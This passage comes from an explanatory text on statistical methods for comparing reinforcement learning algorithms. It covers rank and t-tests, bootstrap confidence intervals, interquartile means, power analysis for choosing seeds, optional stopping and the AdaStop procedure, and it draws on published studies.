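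The Mann-Whitney test does better with log-normal scores because a few very high scores weaken Welch's test, as the 13,800 run did. This advantage appears only with enough runs. With five runs per algorithm, one algorithm must win at least 23 of the 25 pairs to reach significance, which is hard even when the scores are skewed. At the sample sizes typical of reinforcement learning, this study therefore gives little support to the common advice to use a rank test for small, skewed samples.

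The Mann-Whitney test does worst when scores have two peaks and the algorithms differ in spread. The steadier algorithm's scores then lie mostly between the two peaks of the more variable one. Shifting the variable algorithm's scores up modestly raises its mean but changes which algorithm wins in only a few pairs of runs. Welch's test detects the higher mean, while the Mann-Whitney test has little to detect. Its power of 0.33 is a failure if the researcher cares about average return, but not necessarily if they care about how often one algorithm wins.

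### Two kinds of Mann-Whitney false positive

Colas and colleagues warn against the Mann-Whitney test mainly because of its false positives. When both algorithms had two-peaked scores and one had twice the spread, the test rejected the null hypothesis more than 10% of the time at the 0.05 level. When one algorithm had normal scores and the other log-normal scores, the rate was much higher and rose with the number of runs. The medians were equal in both cases, so the paper counted every rejection as an error. But the test controls its error rate for identical distributions, not for equal medians. It detects whether a run of one algorithm has a chance other than 50% of beating a run of the other.

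The result for two-peaked scores is a real problem. If the peaks are symmetrical, the two algorithms have equal means and medians and each wins half the time, so it is wrong to conclude from a significant result that one usually wins. In the earlier coin-toss example, where each run of B beats either all of A's runs or none, the false positive rate was 6.3% with five runs each. With ten runs each it is 10.9%, which agrees with the simulations.

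The result for normal against log-normal scores is different, because two algorithms with equal medians do not always have an equal chance of scoring higher. A random draw from the standard log-normal distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and shifted to a median of zero, is higher than a random draw from the standard normal distribution about 56% of the time. A test that detects this difference should reject more often as runs are added. Colas and colleagues attribute the increase in rejections to the growing number of scores in the long tail, which all rank at the top, but the share of scores in the tail stays the same as the sample grows.

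Welch's test also has problems with skewed scores, rejecting too often even when the two means are equal. When both sets of scores were log-normal with unequal spreads, the tests that compare means rejected about 7% of the time even with more than 50 runs, while the Mann-Whitney test rejected at most 5% of the time once there were more than ten. When one set was normal and the other was log-normal with a larger spread, the tests that compare means rejected about 10% of the time even with large samples.

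The warning is still useful for the many researchers who read a Mann-Whitney result as a statement about medians, but it overstates the problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm usually scores higher.

### SAC against TD3

The simulated distributions are only guesses about what training runs look like, so Colas and colleagues also used real scores from 192 runs each of SAC and TD3. Each run lasted two million steps, and they published the learning curves of all 384. SAC's mean score was about 1,300 points higher than TD3's, and the standard deviations were 1,313 points for SAC and 1,508 for TD3.

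False positives were measured by shifting the scores so that both algorithms had the same centre, then drawing small groups from them. The reported increase in false positives was small and affected the ranked t-test. The high Mann-Whitney error rates from the simulations did not appear with these two algorithms, although other pairs may have score distributions that differ more in shape.

They then measured power for SAC's actual lead and report that reaching 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm for tests of means and 15 to 20 for the Mann-Whitney test and the ranked t-test. The table behind this claim probably has its columns in the wrong order. It lists a power of 0.113 for the Mann-Whitney test with two runs of each algorithm, which is impossible because the smallest p-value with two runs each is 0.333. It also lists zero power for Student's t-test with three runs each.

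Swapping the columns of the two t-tests with those of the two rank tests removes both problems. It also brings the power of Student's t-test close to that of the permutation test, which compares means too. Their powers are then 0.664 and 0.670 with ten runs, and 0.837 and 0.835 with twenty.

With the columns swapped, the conclusion reverses, and the results favour the Mann-Whitney test, which the study advises against. Its power is 0.38 with five runs and 0.77 with ten, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Welch's test. It passes 0.80 between 10 and 15 runs, while Welch's test does so between 15 and 20. This is the study's only comparison on real training runs, and it covers just one pair of algorithms on one task.

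### The advice and its later use

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test with a significance level below 0.05, such as 0.01, to keep the real false positive rate under 5% when scores are not normal. They warn against the Mann-Whitney test unless the researcher has checked that the two distributions have the same shape and spread, which isn't possible with only a handful of runs.

With five runs per algorithm, normal scores and a true gap of two standard deviations, tightening the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the power of Student's t-test from 79% to about 47%. The observed gap must be at least 2.1 pooled standard deviations to be significant, up from 1.5. The difference in the invented data is still significant, with p = 0.001. With five runs per algorithm, the exact Mann-Whitney test can reach 0.01 only if every run of one algorithm scores higher than every run of the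 other.

Patterson and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They recommend bootstrap intervals for most comparisons, and intervals based on Student's t-distribution only if the scores justify them. They caution that bootstrap methods need more data to produce narrow intervals, but with few runs the intervals are too narrow. Their example uses 30 runs, where the bootstrap's error rate is close to 5%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the number of runs each group has in mind.

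Papers from 2026 also differ in which test they use. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with several baselines in ten environments, with ten runs per method. It uses Welch's test because the runs were independent and the variances were unequal in several environments, and it applies a Holm correction across environments. Berthelot and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test for scores with long tails or several peaks, against the 2019 advice.

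*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) has only three training seeds, and a bootstrap over three seeds would have a false positive rate of about 20%. The paper instead keeps the seeds fixed and resamples the tasks, starting from a list of 500. With that many tasks, the interval is wide enough for estimating how these three training runs would do on other tasks of the same kind, but it doesn't include the variation that new training runs would add.

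*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) repeats the 2018 results, including the bootstrap's 10% error rate, for readers who evaluate coding agents. Jarmak considers Welch's test a more defensible default than Student's for small independent samples, and notes that agents, like reinforcement learning runs, may either succeed completely or fail early. Jarmak's description of the 2018 findings as a "study-specific calibration warning" fits only some of them. It fits the slightly high error rate of Welch's test, which depends on how DDPG's scores were distributed, but not the bootstrap's minimum error rates with two and three runs, which apply to any algorithm with continuous scores.

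## Confidence intervals in place of significance tests

Every test so far produces a p-value, which most readers turn into a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Agarwal and colleagues advise reinforcement learning researchers to report the size of an improvement with a confidence interval instead. They object that a verdict has only two values and that researchers misread both. A result that isn't significant does not show that two algorithms are equal. In their Atari data, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. With enough data, a significant result may also reflect a trivial difference, as in the glass furnace experiment, where IBRL beat SAC by 0.1%.

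### What the interval adds to the p-value

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The Welch interval for the gap between two means is

$$(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A) \pm t^*\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B},$$

where $t^*$ is the critical value for Welch's degrees of freedom. In the invented data, the gap is 500 points, its standard error is 100, and the critical value for eight degrees of freedom is 2.306. The interval is therefore 500 ± 231, or 269 to 731 points.

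The p-value of 0.001 shows only that a true gap of zero fits these data badly, while the interval shows which gaps fit them well. Someone who would switch from A to B for a gain of 200 points can do so, because the whole interval lies above 200. If the switch is worthwhile only above 300 points, five runs of each algorithm are too few to decide. Dividing all ten scores by 100 leaves the p-value at 0.001 but shrinks the interval to 2.7 to 7.3 points.

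Intervals are even more useful when a test finds no significant difference, because they show which differences are still compatible with the data. In the comparison of two DDPG versions by Colas and colleagues, the variant led the standard version by 1,382 points with five runs each, and the p-value was 0.10. The Welch interval for that lead runs from about −360 to 3,130, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain that nearly doubles the standard version's mean of 3,523.

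Researchers also misread confidence intervals. The 95% is how often such intervals contain the true gap, not how often they contain the gap found in a repeat experiment. Under the t-test's assumptions, a repeat with ten new seeds would produce a gap inside the original interval only about 86% of the time.

### Excluding zero is a significance test

The Welch interval contains exactly those gaps that Welch's test would not reject at the 0.05 level. It excludes zero whenever p is below 0.05, so checking only whether it contains zero amounts to a significance test. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification with rare classes, counts a win when a bootstrap interval excludes zero and identifies this rule as the usual bootstrap test. *CIG* describes interquartile means with bootstrap intervals as the accepted way to obtain statistically significant results in reinforcement learning, although Agarwal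 and colleagues proposed them as an alternative to seeking statistical significance.

Agarwal and colleagues don't entirely avoid verdicts either. In their appendix, they call a probability of improvement statistically significant when it is above 0.5 and its interval excludes 0.5. They also conclude from heavily overlapping intervals on the DeepMind Control Suite that many published improvements are probably spurious. By their own argument, though, the overlap shows only that the evidence for those improvements is weak, not that the improvements are absent.

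A yes-or-no decision is sometimes unavoidable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who has run 12 configurations of a question-answering system five times each and must decide whether the best one is stable enough to release. Arawjo's software, evalstats, computes intervals for the differences between configurations, widens them to account for the number of comparisons, and groups statistically tied configurations into bands. Arawjo prefers intervals but keeps p-values because many researchers and publication venues expect them.

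Zero is often the wrong threshold for choosing between algorithms. If A and B take the same effort to run, it makes sense to choose B for its higher average even when the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. If B needs ten times the compute, an interval that barely excludes zero is a poor reason to adopt it.

### Comparing two intervals by eye

Many papers draw one interval per algorithm and check whether the two overlap. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) treats methods whose intervals don't overlap as different at the 5% level. With many runs, this rule is too strict. If both means have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the means differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, while a difference of 2.8 is enough in a direct test at the 5% level. The rule's false positive rate is then about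 0.6%.

With three runs on a single task, the same rule is too lenient. A bootstrap resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of being three copies of the lowest run. This exceeds 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% percentile interval is the lowest run, and likewise the upper end is the highest. Two such intervals don't overlap exactly when every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, which happens in 10% of comparisons between identical algorithms.

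It is better to compute a confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms' scores, as Agarwal and colleagues do when the algorithms' separate intervals overlap. With five runs per game, their interval for the difference in median score between their DrQ variant and DER was 0.01 to 0.21 in DrQ's favor, on a scale where 1 is human performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead treats overlapping intervals as showing no significant difference, which can miss real differences.

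### Resampling within each task

Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for a whole benchmark, not for a single task. Suppose an algorithm has $N$ runs on each of $M$ tasks, with scores rescaled to be comparable across tasks. The stratified bootstrap works as follows.

1. For the first task, draw $N$ scores at random from its $N$ runs, with replacement, so that some runs can appear twice and others not at all.
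2. Do the same separately for every other task, without moving scores between tasks.
3. Compute the summary, such as the mean, from all $N \times M$ drawn scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

One can compare two algorithms by resampling the runs of each and recording the difference between the two summaries each time. This resampling happens separately within each game because games differ greatly in difficulty. If scores could move between games, some resamples would contain too many scores from easy games, and the interval would include variation that would not occur if the same benchmark were repeated.

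Three runs of a single task give only ten distinct resamples, and five runs give 126. Pooling 26 tasks with three runs each raises the number to $10^{26}$. More importantly, three runs give a very poor estimate of one task's spread, but over 26 tasks the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average over many tasks is also closer to normally distributed than the average for one task.

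The bootstrap also makes the variance too small by a factor of $(N-1)/N$, however many tasks are pooled. The table shows approximately how often a nominal 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value, assuming normally distributed scores and equally noisy tasks.

| Runs per task | One task | 26 tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | about 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

### Measured coverage

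Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage with 200 DER runs on each of the 26 Atari games. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 random sets of runs, built an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the value computed from all 200 runs. Percentile intervals for the median and the interquartile mean had good coverage from about ten runs per game. With three runs the intervals were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal level. By the calculation behind the table, intervals from three runs need a nominal level of about 98.6% to reach 95% coverage.

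Their intervals for single games did much worse. They needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games coverage was still below 95% with 30. These results come from one algorithm on one benchmark. They also slightly overstate coverage for large samples, because the runs in each sample are among the 200 used to define the true value.

Bootstrap intervals did worse in a harder test in Jordan's *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compared four algorithms on a set of simple tasks. Jordan chose each run's settings at random so that the scores would reflect how hard an algorithm is to use. The intervals for the overall scores failed in 11.2% of 1,000 repetitions with ten runs per task, against a target of 5%, and the rate was still 8.4% with 100 runs. Random settings make some runs diverge, which gives the scores a long lower tail. Jordan's summary also weights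 the tasks by solving a game between the algorithms and an adversary, which adds uncertainty. The two studies are therefore compatible, but ten runs per task is not a safe minimum for every benchmark.

Researchers with a single task cannot pool results across tasks. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) compared interval methods on samples of 2 to 20 observations. For ten draws from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, Student's interval contained the true mean 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an adjusted bootstrap called BCa and 94.2% for the bootstrap t. The bootstrap t computes a t-statistic in every resample and uses those values instead of Student's table. Its intervals were 41% longer than Student's.

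Even the bootstrap t fails with three runs, because one resample in nine consists of a single run copied three times. Such a resample has zero spread and an infinite t-statistic, which makes the interval infinite in both directions. Owen also describes a study of numerical integration in which the percentile bootstrap fell clearly short of 95% coverage in 1,698 of 2,400 cases, while Student's interval did so in three. The errors in that study were nearly symmetric, which suits Student's method. For three to five runs on one task, Student's or Welch's interval is therefore a better default than the percentile bootstrap.

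### Intervals from three seeds

Some recent papers use the bootstrap without the pooling across tasks that makes it work. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes an interquartile mean for each environment and uses a bootstrap test to decide which scores to highlight in its tables. Because it resamples each environment's seeds separately, this procedure has the weaknesses of a single-task bootstrap.

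*How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares a training method called FACTOR with a baseline on three benchmarks, with three seeds on each. Its bootstrap resamples seeds and then the evaluation items within each seed, which correctly treats the training run as the main unit. The intervals on all three benchmarks exclude zero. But a bootstrap interval that uses only the three seed-by-seed differences excludes zero whenever they all have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time when two methods are equally good. Resampling the items widens the interval and lowers this rate somewhat.

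The paper acknowledges that the coverage of its intervals is approximate with three seeds, and considers the consistent direction of its results the strongest evidence. FACTOR won all nine comparisons, one for each seed on each benchmark. If the comparisons are independent, the two-sided probability of winning all nine by chance is 2/512, or 0.004, so the count of wins is more trustworthy here than the three intervals.

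An interval from three seeds can also be narrow by chance. *CRAX* trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two of them, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results.

The stratified bootstrap also treats the benchmark's tasks as fixed, so its interval describes the results that new runs on the same 26 games might give, not how the algorithm would do on other games. Agarwal and colleagues' library, *rliable*, has an option that resamples tasks as well as runs, which gives much wider intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate computer programs. It resamples test scenarios, then the configurations of each scenario, then repeated attempts, because resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty.

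### Interquartile means and the probability of improvement

For a benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues recommend putting the confidence interval around the interquartile mean (IQM). The IQM is the mean of the middle half of the scores, pooled from all runs on all tasks. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it is the average of the 130 scores left after removing the lowest 65 and the highest 65.

The IQM drops the extremes, which stops a few games from dominating the result. In the longer Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond, which inflates a plain mean. The IQM also has less bias than the median when there are few runs. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006.

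The interquartile mean (IQM) does not depend on the exact values in the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. If all 60 runs on an agent's six hardest games are among the 65 scores in the lowest quarter, the agent could get worse on those games without changing the IQM. It could also improve on them without changing the IQM, as long as those scores stayed in the lowest quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the average probability of improvement. Researchers compute the probability of improvement separately for each of the $M$ tasks, as the share of pairs that one algorithm wins, and average the results $q_1, \dots, q_M$:

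$$\bar{q} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_M}{M}.$$ This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so an algorithm that is reliably 1% better on every task gets the same value as one that is reliably 100% better. The average also hides how the wins are spread. Winning 75% of pairs on every task gives 0.75, and so does winning every pair on half the tasks and breaking even on the other half. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

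Each summary ignores something different, so the choice of summary can change which algorithm appears best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that this choice matters materially. It uses the IQM and the optimality gap, which is how far scores fall short of a target on average, here expert performance. The optimality gap gives no credit for exceeding the target, but unlike the IQM it includes every failed run.

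### Ten runs without a failure

Patterson and colleagues object that trimming can discard information a researcher needs about an algorithm. Their example is DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task in which the agent should avoid puddles on its way to a goal. About 5% of DQN runs fail badly, which gives the scores a long lower tail. The probability that ten independent runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

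In an example from Patterson and colleagues, all ten runs did well, so their average was too high and their spread too small. Four kinds of interval, including Student's and the percentile bootstrap, missed the true mean, which the researchers estimated from 250 runs. Resampling cannot fix this, because the ten runs include no failures to resample.

One method, the sample Bernstein interval, did contain the true mean, but it covered most of the range of possible means. Its width includes a term proportional to the full range of possible scores, so it stays wide even when all the runs agree. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with Bernstein intervals but only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

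Owen cites a 1956 theorem that explains why no method avoids this trade-off. Without assumptions about the distribution, any interval guaranteed to contain the true mean 95% of the time must also contain every other value at least 95% of the time, so it is useless. A guarantee is possible if the scores have known limits, but the interval is very wide with few runs. If the invented returns had to lie between 0 and 5,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind, would give each algorithm's mean an interval of about ±3,000 points.

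Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on PuddleWorld, and 30 were enough for an accurate mean. These numbers seem optimistic, because a set of 20 runs has no failures 36% of the time, and a set of 30 has none 21% of the time.

They also ask researchers to be honest about whether the IQM is the quantity they care about or just a convenient way to get by with fewer runs. On a single task, the IQM removes rare failures such as DQN's from the result. In the invented data, when B's worst run collapses to 500, B's mean falls below A's, but its IQM stays at 3600 because trimming removes the collapsed run. A bootstrap interval for this IQM does reflect the collapse, running from 1500 to about 3770, because roughly a quarter of the resamples draw the collapsed run more than once. If no run had collapsed, the interval would not show that a collapse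 was possible.

The objection mainly concerns single tasks. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM for collections of environments, where nearly trivial games such as Pong and nearly impossible ones such as Montezuma's Revenge can distort an average, and they report that its proposers intended it for this purpose. Pooling still doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an algorithm that fails in 5% of its runs on every game can have almost the same IQM as one that never fails. Jordan therefore keeps the mean, arguing that a measure of reliability has to include the lower tail. To keep failures visible, Agarwal and colleagues plot the share of runs that exceeded each possible score.

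Researchers can also report the number of failed runs, with a confidence interval for the failure rate. If none of ten runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

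## How many seeds to run

It helps to choose the number of runs before training starts, because five runs can be too few to detect a real difference and ten can be too few to reveal a rare failure. Researchers usually do this with a power analysis, in which they choose the smallest difference worth detecting and the acceptable error rates, estimate the spread between runs, and calculate how many runs each algorithm needs.

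### The sample-size formula

Suppose both algorithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, each has $n$ runs, and the true gap between their means is $\Delta$. The observed gap then varies around $\Delta$ with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, 80% of experiments have to clear that threshold. A normal variable lands above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time, so $\Delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

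$$\Delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $z_\alpha = 1.96$ for a two-sided significance level of 0.05 and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for 80% power, $n = 2\sigma^2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2/\Delta^2$ is about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. Halving the gap $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power to 90% increases the factor from 15.7 to 21, and a significance level of 0.01 with 80% power increases it to 23. If the algorithms have different variances, $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. If runs come in pairs, the variance of the paired differences replaces $2\sigma^2$.

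The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it assumes the spread is known. A t-test has to estimate the spread, so its critical value is above 1.96. For a gap of one standard deviation, the formula gives 16 runs per algorithm and the t-test needs 17. The error matters most when the formula gives a very small number. If the gap of 500 points and the standard deviation of 158 in the invented data were the true values, the formula would give 1.6, which rounds up to two runs per algorithm. Student's t-test would have a power of only about 40% with two runs per algorithm and about 80% with three.

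### Two versions of DDPG

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG using five runs of each and got means of 3523 and 4905, with a p-value of 0.10. In a power analysis, they calculated that if the true gap equals the observed 1382 points, Welch's test misses it 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% with ten. They then ran ten of each and reported means of 3690 and 5323, with p = 0.0037.

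The miss rates of 51% and 19% match a one-sided test, whereas the p-value of 0.10 is two-sided. For a two-sided test at 0.05, the miss rates are about 64% and 31%, and reaching 80% power requires 13 runs of each version. The printed means and standard deviations of the ten-run experiment give a two-sided p-value of about 0.011, not 0.0037, but the difference is significant at 0.05 either way.

Using the observed gap as the target is a more general problem. A result close to the significance threshold always has about 50% power against its own observed gap, so the 51% mostly restates the p-value. The observed gap is also a noisy estimate, and if the true gap were half as large, 80% power would take about 46 runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* instead recommends targeting the smallest improvement the researcher would care about and estimating the spread from a pilot study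 of about ten seeds.

### The trap in pilot studies

The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, which a small pilot estimates badly. Colas and colleagues describe an example with normal scores, a true standard deviation of 1 for both algorithms and a gap of 0.9. Their calculation, again one-sided, gives 17 runs for 80% power. If a pilot of five runs puts both standard deviations at 0.6, an error they call large but possible, the same calculation gives seven runs, which have a power of only about 48%.

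If scores are normal, a standard deviation estimated from five runs of one algorithm is at most 0.6 times the true value about one time in six. Pooling the variances of both algorithms reduces that chance to about 6%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation prescribes. But the calculation may prescribe only ten runs, so 20 pilot runs are a lot. Planning with a pessimistic standard deviation is a safeguard that requires fewer pilot runs. Under the same normality assumption, the true standard deviation exceeds 1.56 times a five-run estimate only 20% of the time, but planning with this larger value requires 2.4 times as many runs.

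The formula does not cover rank tests, and *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimates their power by simulation instead. In its noisiest environment, a Mann-Whitney test with five seeds found no significant difference between its method, Simple-PAT, and four baselines. The simulation divides each method's five results by their geometric mean, draws $n$ of them with replacement, multiplies the baseline's draws by 1.5 (larger results are worse here) and applies the test. Across 4,000 repetitions, the power was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. With fifteen real seeds, the test rejected the null hypothesis against every baseline at p < 0.002. The simulated figures are probably optimistic, because resampling five results never produces a run worse than the worst of them and gives a spread about a tenth too small.

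### What small gains need

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, applies the formula to language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per configuration, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. A 1-point gain would take about 390.

The table turns the question round. It gives the smallest true gap that Student's t-test detects with 80% power.

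| Runs per algorithm | In standard deviations | Language models (spread of 5 points) | Invented data (spread of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 15 points | 485 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 points | 320 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.6 points | 209 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4.5 points | 144 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 points | 63 |

Verma also includes a chart of how far to trust an observed gain. A 5-point gain from three seeds is labelled "suggestive" in the chart but described as defensible in the caption. "Suggestive" is more accurate but still generous, since a t-test with three runs detects a true 5-point gain only about 16% of the time. The chart also applies a formula for planning the number of seeds to finished results. The formula allows for the observed gain being smaller than the true gain by chance, so an observed 5-point gain with 16 seeds is well past the significance threshold, at p = 0.008.

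Lowering the variance can reduce the number of seeds needed. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model stored in 4-bit format had about a third of the seed-to-seed standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the calculated number of seeds from 56 to about seven. That saving is only as reliable as the two estimated standard deviations, so the pilot trap applies here too. The choice of score also affects how many seeds are needed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate. Detecting the same gap in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of that verdict's variance came from randomness in the evaluation episodes.

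The spread across seeds also differs between tasks in the same benchmark. In the 20-seed runs of *CRAX*, the half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was around 5% on the two easiest tasks and around 30% on the three hardest. If these are ordinary t-based intervals, the standard deviations are roughly 7% and 42% of the mean, and detecting a 20% improvement would take four seeds on an easy task and about 70 on a hard one.

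A few seeds may also not be enough to tell which kind of task a researcher has. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the two tasks whose three-seed intervals were too narrow, the results of the next 17 runs disagreed with those of the first three, and nothing in the early intervals indicated that this would happen.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 with five seeds may want to train a few more and test again. This is called optional stopping, and it raises the false positive rate, because each new test is another chance to get a p-value below the threshold by luck.

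Adding seeds until a result is significant raises the false positive rate, and the increase is easy to calculate for the sign test, which treats each pair of runs as a coin toss. With six pairs, the result is significant only if one algorithm wins all six (p = 0.031). With nine pairs it must win at least eight, and with twelve at least ten (p = 0.039 in both cases). Suppose a researcher compares two identical algorithms, testing after six pairs, then after nine if the result isn't significant, then after twelve if it still isn't. The chance of a false positive is about 7%, compared with less than 4% for any one of these tests alone.

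- After six pairs, 2 of the 64 possible sequences are significant, or 3.1%.
- Another 12 of the 512 sequences of nine become significant at the second test, or 2.3%. In these, the losing algorithm's only win came among the first six pairs.
- Another 66 of the 4,096 sequences of twelve become significant at the third test, or 1.6%.

The total false positive rate is 7.1%, although no single test has an error rate above 3.9%. Testing more often raises the total. For normal scores with a known spread and equally spaced tests at the 0.05 level, the false positive rate is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, simulated studies with 100 such tests and found false positives in 37.6% of them. Without a limit on the number of tests, one will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

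Adding seeds after a first test is legitimate if the significance threshold accounts for it. For example, testing twice at a threshold of 0.025 keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 0.05. The increase from five to fifteen seeds in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* is therefore harmless even if the researchers decided on it after the null result, since the p-values below 0.002 are well under 0.025. It is also safe to treat the first runs as a pilot and test only the new ones, but this wastes compute.

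Anytime-valid methods allow any number of looks at the data. One of them replaces the p-value with an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A researcher can update it after every run and reject the null hypothesis when it reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever does so is at most 1/20. According to the review, this protection lowers power. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a procedure meant to lose less power. It starts from an ordinary test with a planned number of runs. At each step it computes the probability that the finished test would reject, assuming that the missing runs follow the null hypothesis, and it stops when this probability is high enough. In the simplest case, if the planned test has a level of 0.025 and the null hypothesis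 is true, that probability reaches one half in at most 5% of experiments.

### AdaStop

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop for reinforcement learning, where runs usually finish in batches. The researcher fixes the batch size $N$, the maximum number of looks at the data $K$ and the error rate $\alpha$ in advance. For two algorithms, each look works as follows.

1. Train $N$ new runs of each algorithm.
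2. Compute the absolute difference between the two algorithms' total scores over all runs so far.
3. Shuffle the algorithm labels within each batch, in all possible ways or in 10,000 random ones, and compute the same difference for each shuffle.
4. Set a threshold that at most a share $\alpha/K$ of the shuffles exceed for the first time at this look.
5. If the real difference exceeds the threshold, stop and report a difference. Otherwise train another batch, or give up after look $K$.

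Each look adds at most $\alpha/K$ to the chance of a false positive, so $K$ looks add at most $\alpha$. For more than two algorithms, the procedure compares the largest observed difference with the largest difference in each shuffle, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below $\alpha$.

With batches of five and up to six looks, the significance threshold at the first look is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. If all five runs of one algorithm score higher than all five runs of the other, the p-value is 0.0079, so AdaStop would stop after the first batch on the invented data. If the researcher had allowed for seven looks, the threshold would be 0.0071 and no result from the first batch could end the experiment.

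AdaStop's error guarantee for algorithms with equal means holds only in large samples, so Mathieu and colleagues tested it with batches of $N = 5$ runs and up to $K = 5$ looks at the data. When one algorithm had two equally likely outcomes, one above and one below the other's mean, the error rate rose to as much as 9.5%. When one algorithm did slightly worse than the other in 90% of runs and much better in the rest, with the means still equal, the error rate reached about 20%. They advise choosing $N$ and $K$ so that $N \times K$ is at least 30.

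The AdaStop paper measured how many runs the method saves on the published SAC and TD3 runs. With batches of four and up to five looks, AdaStop had a power of 0.82 and used an average of 12 runs per algorithm, out of a maximum of 20. The paper compares this with 15 runs for a t-test, a figure taken from the 2019 table. The columns of that table are probably in the wrong order. If they are, a t-test needs between 15 and 20 runs, and AdaStop saves more than the paper reports. The Mann-Whitney test would then need between 10 and 15, about the same as AdaStop's average.

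The savings depend on the algorithms performing differently. On HalfCheetah, AdaStop separated SAC from three other algorithms after five runs each. On Hopper, it separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO after ten, but used all 30 runs on SAC and PPO without finding a difference. A researcher therefore needs enough compute for the maximum number of runs. Stopping early also exaggerates the measured gap, because a comparison is more likely to stop when chance has made the gap larger.

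### More runs for the baseline

Baseline runs sometimes take little compute or are already public, so a baseline may have more runs than the new method. This doesn't bias a comparison of means, and the extra runs make it more precise. The variance of the difference in means is $\sigma^2(1/n_A + 1/n_B)$, so 20 baseline runs and five of the new method give the same precision as eight of each. With five runs of the new method, even unlimited baseline runs would only match the precision of ten of each.

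Extra baseline runs stop helping sooner with Welch's test, because its degrees of freedom fall towards those of the smaller group. If both algorithms have the same sample variance, the smallest significant gap between their means is 1.46 standard deviations with five runs each and about 1.2 with five against twenty. Baseline runs beyond twenty don't lower it. Student's test gains more from them, but it gives too many false positives if the new method is the more variable one. Extra baseline runs are most useful when several new methods share one baseline. With four new methods and a fixed total number of runs, the best split gives the baseline about twice as many runs as each new method.

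Uneven tuning distorts a comparison more than uneven numbers of runs do. Patterson and colleagues compare a simple Q-learning agent with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander. DQN looks much worse with default settings chosen for another environment, but it improves greatly after retuning. Running more seeds with the default settings would only have made the estimate of an unfair comparison more precise. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm, and would rather give the baseline a small advantage than overstate the new method.

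### Choosing settings and seeds after seeing results

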